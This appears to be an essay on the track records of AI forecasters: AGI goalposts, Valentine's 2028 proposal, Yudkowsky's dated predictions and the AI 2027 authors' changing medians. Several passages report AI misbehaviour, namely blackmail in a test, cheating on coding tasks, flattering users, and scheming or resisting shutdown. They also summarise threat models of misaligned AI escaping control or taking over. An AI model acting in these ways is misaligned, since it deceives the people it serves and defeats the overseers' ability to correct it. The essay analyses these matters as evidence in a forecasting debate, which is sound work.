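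The psychologists Monin and Santoro found something similar in an experiment, Stanford's business school reports. They gave half of about 800 people an article about the AI revolution and the other half an article about trees. Those who read about AI then rated personality, morality and relationships, traits people think machines lack, as more essential to being human than the others did. But the participants were judging human nature, so the result supports the charge against AI sceptics only indirectly.

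Some demanding standards for AGI are also old. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to joke, fight, play office politics, look after a car and read Shakespeare, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee, so someone who says today that AGI has to be able to work in a kitchen hasn't raised the bar.

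A sceptic can also have a good reason to raise the bar. Passing a test is evidence of general ability only if there is no narrow way to pass it, and there turned out to be a narrow way to play chess well. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues for better measures of machine cognition in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Replacing a bad test corrects an error. But a sceptic who had said that machines were 30 years from passing the old test still got that date wrong, and should say so.

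The best-prepared sceptics set their criteria in advance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten varied tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, responded to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by declaring that "AGI has arrived", Marcus cited that list in reply, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also said of AGI that "I do think we're there". Neither Huang nor Brockman defined the term, so the goalposts can also be moved by lowering the standard to fit a claim of success.

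Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, had said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Replacing a beaten test is fair under a rule like that, published in advance, even though it could look like raising the bar.

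Vaguer standards are harder to defend. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark, a standard too vague to score a forecast against. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford set a much lower bar in 2023, when they argued that the language models of the time already counted as AGI. As Musser notes, AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago and still falls short of others.

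Much of this dispute is about the word "intelligence", which people may use as they like. It matters to forecasts of danger when someone expected to be safe because machines couldn't do a particular task. If a sceptic expected no danger before 2050 because machines couldn't do original mathematics, and machines now do it, the sceptic has lost that reason for feeling safe, even if they say the mathematics didn't take intelligence.

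### The 2028 proposal

Few people who worry about AI say in advance when they would stop worrying. Valentine (2025) tried to get them to do so in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a June 2025 post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Without asking anyone to stop yet, he proposed that the forum should "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if 2028 came and the situation felt basically the same as it had in mid-2025.

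Valentine started from the impression that alarm about AI seems to keep rising without the predicted danger ever arriving. A friend had compared this to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a looping sound seems to climb in pitch forever. Valentine's parents remembered warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that population collapse would end civilisation before 2000, so later scares left them unmoved. He expected people in 2028 to say that timelines had turned out a little longer than they thought, but that AGI was still very close.

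They might well say that, but they would also say it if the alarm were justified. One commenter recalled that self-driving cars had seemed close in 2013. Another recalled that the cryptocurrency Ethereum had delayed a major technical change for years. In June 2022 that commenter's brother bet that the change was at least two years off, but it happened that September. Telling a loop from a real climb takes a measure other than how alarmed people feel. AI's abilities have certainly climbed since Valentine wrote. AGI Society reports that by September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

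That progress exposes an ambiguity in the proposal. Valentine's first condition, that the situation feels basically unchanged, already looks unlikely to hold in 2028. But elsewhere he says it will be time to reconsider if 2028 brings more evidence of "increasing direness" than of "actual manifest doom", which could easily happen after two years of very fast progress. Anyone expecting disaster in the 2030s has also predicted this for 2028, so it can't count against them.

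Valentine compared the review date to a collective stop-loss order, which is an instruction investors give in advance to sell a share if it falls to a set price. The idea is sound, because people who wait until a deadline has passed to decide what it means will find reasons to carry on. He also saw that a warning can prevent what it predicts, so if the events of the *AI 2027* scenario didn't happen, its readers could say the warning had worked. He asked what evidence would distinguish a successful warning from a forecast that had been wrong all along.

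Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the date. He said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period, and that 2028 was the wrong time to judge, going by about 80% of registered predictions. Another commenter's models of "AI Doom" and "AI fizzle" made many of the same predictions for the next few years, so events in those years would do little to show which was right. Valentine said he hadn't known this, and that almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years.

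He had some excuse. One commenter pointed out that the forecasts with the earliest dates had received the most publicity, and that people frightened by those forecasts ought to reconsider if 2028 looked much like 2025. Habryka agreed that coverage was skewed towards very short timelines, and expected many people to conclude that forecasters had confidently predicted them. This seems right to me as far as it goes. If 2027 passes without the predicted events, people should have less trust in whatever made those forecasts popular, even if they have little reason to lose trust in the forecasters who disagreed.

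Another commenter predicted that both sides would feel vindicated in 2028. Valentine would conclude that the forum never changes its mind, and the forum's members would conclude that they had been right to ignore him, since few of them had ever been sure that AGI would arrive before 2028.

### Does the motive matter?

Valentine also tentatively suggested that the alarm may come from a trauma that many clever people carry from before they could speak, which makes the world itself look horrifying to them. In his account, they describe the horror to each other and briefly feel heard, but the pain remains, so they have to describe something worse. He said in the comments that he cared more about a general pattern, in which predictions spread because they are frightening, whether or not they are true.

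One commenter found Valentine's argument too much like Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for assuming someone is wrong and then explaining why they came to be wrong. Another wrote that whether it is dangerous to build a superintelligence nobody can control doesn't depend on whether Hinton and other worried researchers "were held as a baby". Valentine answered that he wasn't trying to refute the danger. A person can have a panic attack in a building that really is on fire, and proving that the fire is real doesn't settle whether the person is panicking.

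Both points seem correct, and they are compatible. If people would predict doom whether or not it was coming, their prediction is not evidence either way, but their arguments still need to be examined. The same is true of an executive who would predict a glorious future whatever the facts, because investors like to hear it.

The psychological claim can be tested now. One commenter reasoned that dates affect people's emotions far more than they matter for strategy, so a community obsessed with dates would support Valentine, while strong interest in the dry technical work of looking inside AI models would count against him. After weighing many such signs, the commenter guessed that most people involved in AI safety fit Valentine's description, though a distinct group did not. Another commenter suggested giving worried people a standard mood questionnaire and checking whether those who took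 up exercise or meditation became less likely to believe in the danger. Neither test is strong, but both are better than waiting until 2028.

### What a workable review date would need

The date for reviewing a forecast should come from the forecast itself. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, someone who gave it an 80% chance of arriving by then has a lot to review in January 2028, but someone who gave it 8% has almost nothing. One commenter suggested that people who believe the world will end in 2027 should commit to relaxing in 2028, and that those who say 2030 or later should take a break in 2026 and then get back to work.

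Another proposed waiting until the community's 99th-percentile date, the point by which it is 99% sure that disaster would have become obvious, arguing that relaxing too early is much worse than worrying too long. High stakes can justify guarding against an unlikely danger, but they don't justify waiting to revise its probability. The 99th percentile may also be 50 years away for a forecaster who gives some probability to very late dates. Valentine said that if there was no way to tell for at least a decade, it began to sound like astrology.

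Forecasters can make the two easier to tell apart by naming observations due before the deadline and saying in advance how each would change the forecast. Vladimir Nesov did part of this in reply to Valentine. He expected the rapid growth in spending on AI training to end in 2027–2029 unless AGI arrived first, and he expected the effect to show in the models about a year later. He wrote that if the growth ended without taking AI past some critical threshold, that would be the reason to expect longer timelines. If he gives this reason in 2030 for moving his forecast later, readers can check that he stated it in advance.

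Another commenter said that if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, their probability that current methods would scale to superintelligence would drop from about 80% to about 70%. Today's 80% must equal the average of the values it might later take, weighted by their likelihood. Since none of those values can exceed 100%, the commenter must have given such a paper at least a one-in-three chance. If they gave it an even chance, its appearance should raise their probability to 90%. In September 2026, according to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the commenter accepts that as groundbreaking, they must raise their probability above 80%.

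The two sides also have to disagree about the observation, and they didn't disagree about "things feel the same". The forecaster has to publish it, too. One of the commenters who thought a single breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI had written down specific predictions and "stored them somewhere safe", to avoid helping anyone build it. Someone else objected that the commenter should at least say when they would count the idea as refuted, which they could have done without revealing the idea.

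People's memories of their past forecasts are weak evidence of honest revision. A commenter who had followed the subject since the early 2000s recalled that he or she first expected superintelligence around 2035–2045, gave up on that by about 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and returned to it when something did. An honest forecaster should move in both directions like this, but the account is a recollection, and Tetlock's experts sincerely misremembered their own estimates.

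## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from named years to no dates

Yudkowsky has publicly forecast the effects of advanced technology since 1996, when he was 17, so his record is one of the longest in this debate. At first he named years freely, and nearly all of them have passed. Today he thinks a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but he declines to say when that will happen. His critics treat his early dates as a reason to discount his current confidence.

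### Nanotechnology as the danger, AI as the rescue

Yudkowsky's earliest dates were for the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human, and not for a disaster. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), a letter to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology, he put the Singularity in "approximately 2025". He assumed the brain performed 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day 10¹². At one doubling every 18 months, computers would close that gap in about 25 years. They would then do the research themselves, so each doubling in their speed would halve the time needed for the next. The doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, and the whole infinite series would be over in three years.

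In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), Yudkowsky announced a web page that urged people to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Ten days later, he concluded that "human history ends in less than thirty years", and he was looking forward to it. He also called his arguments "totally implausible" and his answers probably incorrect, so it would be unfair to treat his 2025 deadline as a confident forecast.

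By 1999 Yudkowsky expected a catastrophe from nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) rather than from AI. In *Re: Major Technologies* (1999) he argued that nanotech weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, easier to develop in secret and better suited to a first strike, so deterrence would fail. He concluded, "So the world will blow up. This is the logical consequence." He thought humanity's main hope was to build a superhuman AI first.

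That January he listed "grey goo", self-copying machines that run wild and consume everything, among the most likely ways for the world to end. In November, in *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)* (1999), he wrote that grey goo didn't worry him, because any half-sane designer could prevent it, and that the danger was war. When a forecaster changes the mechanism but keeps the conclusion, that is some reason to doubt the forecast, though his January version had also included war.

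Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", a prediction that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which Yudkowsky kept editing until 2001, he gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the median. He then moved the median to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs. He projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought it likely that most people would be casualties and was less sure that everyone would die, though he saw "a significant probability" of extinction.

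Yudkowsky thought AI would arrive in about 2020 if research continued at its current rate, which would be too late to help. In *Re: Singularity?* (1999) he wrote that AI researchers would need until then to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005.

### Nine-tenths by 2020

In January 2001 a member of the list recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had gone from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked why. Yudkowsky replied, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), that the range still went up to 2020, but 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. He had decided that the brain needs its enormous parallel power mainly because neurons are slow, and that a fast computer could do the same work with a thousand to ten thousand times fewer operations. By his 1996 arithmetic, that shortens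 the wait by 15 to 20 years, which would move the 2025 date to between 2005 and 2010. Nanotechnology had also moved faster than he expected.

These are legitimate reasons to revise a prediction, and he gave them before any deadline had passed. But he put first his claim that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers, which nobody else could check and which turned out to be wrong.

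That October, in *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001), he described a probability curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. It assumed that there was no nuclear war or similar upheaval and that the Singularity Institute existed. He had helped to start the institute the year before, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a second message under the same title, a day later, he wrote that 2005–2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". He would extend the range to 2025 only if nobody organised a drive for the Singularity. Of later dates, he wrote, "If it happens in 2050, it doesn't happen." He acknowledged that he was opening himself to being proved wrong.

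Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, and both of its conditions held, so they don't excuse the error. He had given the actual outcome at most a 10% chance. A sceptic who in 2001 gave superhuman AI a 10% chance by 2020 would have given that outcome 90%, so the odds on Yudkowsky's forecast relative to the sceptic's should have dropped at least ninefold. The failed nanotechnology forecast adds less evidence against him than a second failure normally would, because fast progress in nanotechnology was one of his reasons for the early AI date.

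Yudkowsky predicted that within about 20 years nanotechnology would cause disaster and AI would rescue humanity. Those predictions failed, but they were not predictions of AI doom. They are evidence about how confidently he forecasts new technology.

### Should the old record count?

Garfinkel argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky's earlier predictions should affect how much people defer to him about the risk from AI. By then Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, which had badly frightened some newcomers to the subject. Garfinkel concluded only that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than to anyone else clever who had thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel himself estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, which he called extremely high.

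Besides the nanotechnology and AI dates, Garfinkel listed claims without deadlines. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team that finds a few deep insights, builds "a brain in a box in a basement" with little computing power, and sets off an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought that computing power and content, roughly what people now call data, would matter more. The AI systems of the following years needed vast amounts of both, so a claim about how AI will be developed can fail even if it names no year. Garfinkel noted that Hanson had also been wrong to praise CYC, a project that now looks like a dead end.

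The replies were heated. One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays. Garfinkel had already mentioned Yudkowsky's age, but thought that twenty wasn't all that young and that the belief closely resembled Yudkowsky's current one. Both held that a new technology would probably kill everyone soon and that most experts hadn't noticed. Yudkowsky had also built an organisation around the earlier belief.

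The same commenter complained of cherry-picking. Garfinkel had used that word himself, and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the selection by saying that many people already held Yudkowsky in very high regard and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. That seems fair as a correction to an inflated reputation, but it doesn't measure Yudkowsky's overall accuracy.

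Another objection, that the AI date was never confident, fails because Yudkowsky gave the range 2005 to 2020 a 90% probability in an October 2001 message. The Singularity Institute predicted that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Taken alone, that wording does sound more like a 70% range than a 90% one, as the commenter thought.

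The best defence of Yudkowsky is that he disowned the work. His website asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". One reply was that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Another was that someone who visibly learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Both replies are true, so it matters what he learned. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's published regrets were mostly about taking so long to see that AI itself was dangerous, and hardly at all about being overconfident on dates.

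Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that people who develop new ideas will have mixed records, and that people with clean records have often made no big claims. Ngo would rather discount Yudkowsky's numbers and still take his ideas seriously. For example, if an organisation's value depends on claims that Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and Ngo thinks are 10% likely, halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight produces an estimate of about 20%. The organisation is then worth only about twice what Ngo alone would have said.

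Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered with a case in which the number matters a lot. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone must think that preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000, while someone who puts the chance of AI doom below 50% thinks it helps in more than half. Shah seems right that a funder deciding whether to support pandemic prevention has to care whose probabilities are better calibrated, though this doesn't weaken Ngo's point about where good ideas come from.

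Yudkowsky once made a version of Garfinkel's argument. In 1999 another member of the Extropians' list told him that a superhuman AI was more than 99% likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied by asking who is more likely to be totally wrong about a controversial question with no immediate evidence, someone who is 70% sure or someone who is 99% sure.

### Why he stopped naming years

He gave up on dates gradually. In a 2013 exchange on LessWrong, a colleague put the median for roughly human-level AI near the end of the century. Yudkowsky called this "enormously optimistic" and listed what he would conclude if AGI came only in 2120 without any great catastrophe before then. He would infer, for example, that computing power had stopped growing within a decade or two and that academic AI research had stagnated. He gave no year of his own, but anyone could have checked some of these conclusions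 in the 2020s.

By 2021 he had a general argument against predicting when AGI will arrive, which he presented in a long invented dialogue. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for about 2010 by estimating the brain's computing power and extending a graph of computer speeds. Moravec's hardware forecast was off by only two years. But Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how fast people learn to design minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of that knowledge. A graph can be used to estimate the first, but nobody knows the other two, and not knowing even one of them makes any predicted date unreliable.

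This is a good argument, and it refutes the young Yudkowsky's forecasts as well as Moravec's. The 1996 letter extended the same kind of graph, and the date shifted to 2008 because he made a new guess about how much computing power a mind needs. He may or may not have drawn the lesson from his own mistake.

He still thought some things about the future were predictable. People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, though hardly anyone foresaw that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. He expected AGI to come eventually because researchers keep making progress on a problem that human brains show to be solvable. But he thought the year usually can't be predicted until about two years beforehand, and often not even then. So he wrote, "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions.

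The argument supports very wide forecasts better than it supports giving none. Someone who doesn't know two of the three inputs can spread the probability over many decades, and the same dialogue includes advice that people who can't find a sharper model should put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this, saying that his younger self had at least been "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", whereas a forecaster with a dignified, wide distribution around the same bad median might never have noticed. Wide forecasts do have that drawback, but they can still be scored, unlike a refusal to forecast.

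He also excused his teenage self for writing "2020" with no distribution around it, on the grounds that almost nobody put probabilities on such things in 1999. But *The Plan to Singularity* shows that he was one of the few who did, since it includes the 95% range for nanotechnology and a remark that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

Yudkowsky has still agreed to some deadlines since he began to fear AI, in his bets with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Paul Christiano.

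### A claim with no deadline

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, relies on the same distinction. They think the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than the date. The title is a conditional and includes no prediction of when or whether anyone will build it.

Years that pass without superintelligence aren't evidence against this claim, or against Benson-Tilsen's view that AGI will kill everyone, unless whatever would make superintelligence deadly also makes it harder to build. Faster progress doesn't support the claim either, because AI researchers may reach superintelligence sooner than the sceptics thought and find that it's friendly.

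Adding a timeline turns the conditional into a dated forecast. Someone who is 95% sure of the conditional and gives superintelligence an even chance by 2035 is committed to a chance of nearly 48% that by then someone will have built a superintelligence that kills everyone. As years pass without superintelligence, that number falls because superintelligence by 2035 becomes less likely, but the 95% doesn't change.

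The conditional would be false if someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and everybody lived, but people might not agree that this had happened. Yudkowsky and Soares define the threshold as the point after which humans can no longer stop the AI, and an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. An AI that has crossed the threshold but never tries to kill everyone looks much like one that hasn't crossed it. A defender could also say that the methods had changed too much for the claim to apply. So the claim needs an observable resolution criterion, such as AI systems having run most laboratories, factories and armies for ten years.

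### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of how training shapes an AI's motives, rather than the missing date. They argue that such a theory should predict something about the AIs people already have, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that critics say will destroy the world through its work.

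The theory compares training to evolution. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up liking ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be helpful will similarly leave it with strange preferences that only partly overlap with helpfulness, and that a powerful AI would pursue those preferences at humanity's expense. When critics point out that today's chatbots are mostly friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained them to sound friendly, so their friendliness is little evidence of their underlying preferences.

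Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings in biscuits might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but they consider the poisoning theory silly without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how readily these models would behave well, and then said their theory had been compatible with these models all along.

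The biscuit comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust colleagues because they have long experience with human beings, almost none of whom poison the office. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could get away with it.

The essay is also inconsistent, because it calls the theory unfalsifiable but cites evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad AI behaviour as support for the theory, including blackmailing someone in a test, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, and so is evidence against alien motives. They also say the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If these observations count against the theory, as they argue, then it has made predictions that can be tested.

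One reader who commented on the essay's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Another thought "alien" was a red herring, since a single human who became superintelligent might also be disastrous, simply by wanting different things from everyone else. That seems right, and it weakens the essay's reply about the six behaviours, because an AI that would kill to avoid being switched off is dangerous even though some people would do the same.

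The most interesting answer came from an earlier argument on LessWrong, where Barnett had made the same charge against MIRI. One commenter held that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. By that standard, the commenter argued, pessimists had made plenty of risky predictions against people who thought AGI impossible within a lifetime or expected AI to remain a mere tool. But pessimists and people who expected the same machines with a better outcome had made no risky predictions against each other. Another commenter replied that rival claims aren't always equally testable, since "the sky is green" and "the sky isn't green" can both be tested but "the sky may or may not be green" can't. A third suggested that people should be suspicious of high confidence in a claim that is hard to check.

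That last suggestion seems the most useful. A claim can be hard to test and still be true. Barnett thinks doom this century is less than 20% likely, while MIRI thinks it is more than 80% likely without a global pause, and these views are about equally hard to test. But a forecaster who can't point to successful tests has less reason to give a very high or very low probability.

### Evidence short of catastrophe

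Both sides treat the behaviour of current AIs as evidence when it suits them, and an example with invented numbers shows what doing so consistently would involve. Suppose the chance that an AI is caught seriously scheming against its developers in a given year is 40% if Yudkowsky and Soares are right and 10% if Barnett and colleagues are. One such case would multiply the odds that the pessimists are right by four. A year without one would multiply them by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, so four clean years would slightly more than cancel one bad case. The pessimists can reasonably say that good behaviour is weak evidence and bad behaviour is strong evidence, but if they want to keep the list of six, they have to count good behaviour as some evidence against their view.

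The theory's boldest claim is probably that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict". Barnett and colleagues disagree. They hold that "you do get what you train for", just as someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. Developers could test this by predicting in writing, before they train a model, how it will behave in situations unlike its training, especially ones where it has new powers and no sign that anyone is watching. The book's case would be much weaker if such predictions kept coming true as models grew more capable, while repeated failures would make the case for worrying less much weaker.

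Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons learned before the threshold may not hold after it, and that engineers get only one try. Barnett and colleagues think there is no sharp threshold. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that stage people could find faults and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

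Yudkowsky and Soares have already said that slow, visible progress through that middle stage wouldn't reassure them, though it might look like evidence for Barnett and colleagues. They compare AIs to captive dragons that will roast their keepers once grown, however long that takes. If the speed of growth matters so little, a sudden leap in AI's abilities shouldn't make them much more confident in their prediction either.

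## AI 2027 and its authors' changing medians

Daniel Kokotajlo gives probabilities for when human-level AI will arrive, which Yudkowsky refuses to do. Public records of Kokotajlo's probabilities go back to 2018, and he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project now publish new ones every few months. 2027 hasn't begun, so the deadline in their best-known forecast, AI 2027, hasn't passed. But in 2025 they moved their dates two or three years later, which newspapers reported as a postponement of doom, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

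### The scenario and what its authors believed

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its programming and then its research. AI fully automates coding in 2027, and by October OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher called Agent-4. The company then has to decide what to do about Agent-4, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, with superintelligence arriving only in these endings.

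Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, described the possible outcomes in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them, so even the scenario did not predict extinction in 2027. If developers aligned the AI successfully, power would by default end up with fewer than a hundred technology magnates and US officials.

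Alexander also asked whether the authors really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no". While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves AI) moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, the co-author who did much of the forecasting, had a median of 2031 for AGI.

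In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode rather than his median, so the date in the title had become a weaker claim.

It may have been weaker still because the authors wrote the story one period at a time, each time asking what would plausibly follow. One of them said on LessWrong that the scenario was close to the years most of them considered most likely, around 2027–2028. A reader replied that always choosing the most likely next step gives a story that is faster than the most likely total. Suppose a project has five steps, and each takes three months with 60% probability or nine months with 40%. If every step takes its most likely time, the project lasts 15 months, but the chance of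 this is only 8%. The most likely total is 27 months, with two slow steps, which has a 35% chance.

### Two records since 2018

In January 2026 Lifland compiled both men's past medians for the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last two rows of the table come from later updates. "AGI" mostly means TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

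| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
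| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the group) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the group) |

Some of the entries are less certain than they look. Lifland guessed the 2070 median, which Kokotajlo never stated, from a Metaculus forecast in which Kokotajlo gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040. The 2050 median was guessed in the same way from a later forecast of 40%.

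In the November 2020 entry, Kokotajlo was forecasting a different event. He wrote that he had "something like 50% chance that the point of no return will happen by 2030". That point could come before AGI, if people lose their chance to steer events while AI is still weak, or years after it, as in Alexander's forecast. The following August he put his median for AI at 2029, so he probably expected the two events at around the same time. But the drop from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 is partly due to the forecasts being for different events. Lifland gives no reason for the drop. GPT-3, the first language model to show that size alone could produce broad abilities, came out that summer and may have contributed.

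Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 around the time he worked at OpenAI, which he joined in early 2022 by his own account and late that year according to Lifland's note. His median then stayed at 2027 for more than two years, so by early 2025 it was about two and a half years away instead of five. Those years passing without the predicted AI should by itself have pushed his median later, so he must have thought that progress in 2023 and 2024 made up for it.

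In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 and credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic known as "benchmarks and gaps". They estimated when AI would reach top scores on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for everything that separates such tasks from real work. Kokotajlo also wrote that the argument probably convinced him because his intuitions had already changed, after events such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (training on huge amounts of text).

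In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought that people with short timelines were more likely to go into AI and AI safety. He moved his median from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, after he and the crowd "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions). By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suspects that GPT-4 was part of the reason. He moved to 2035 later in 2024, and remembers only that this was at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

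If Lifland moved towards his colleagues' views and Kokotajlo moved towards Lifland's argument, their agreement about the direction is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. Lifland's next move, to 2032 in December 2024, has better support. AI systems had scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and early versions of the group's own model were giving earlier dates than he had thought likely.

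### The 2025 model and titotal's critique

The model behind *AI 2027* had two variants, whose medians for a "superhuman coder" were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030. He allowed for the chance that the model was flawed or left something out, and gave some weight to other methods that gave later dates.

The scenario spread far beyond the people who normally read AI forecasts. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. A blogger called titotal had planned to ignore it and wait for its predictions to fail. But it kept spreading, so in mid-2025 titotal went through the code of the timelines forecast.

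Titotal mainly criticized the assumed shape of progress. One variant of the model extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In some of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, any number of doublings fit within 50 months. The first ten take about 33 months, and the next ten, which multiply the horizon by another thousand, take only 11 more. The curve therefore predicts very capable AI within about four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is now or how capable it has to become. Yudkowsky's 1996 letter, in which each doubling took half as long as the last, has the same mathematical structure.

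This means that the assumption about the shape of the progress curve determined much of the forecast, and that measurements of current AI affected it less than a reader would have guessed from the amount of modelling. AI that helps to build better AI is still a real reason to expect progress to accelerate.

The authors replied that the critique didn't overturn their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that it wouldn't move their overall median much. They later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes might plausibly move it significantly. They also apologised for changing the published forecast without announcing it. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, which he attributed to corrections to the model and to "downlift", presumably METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

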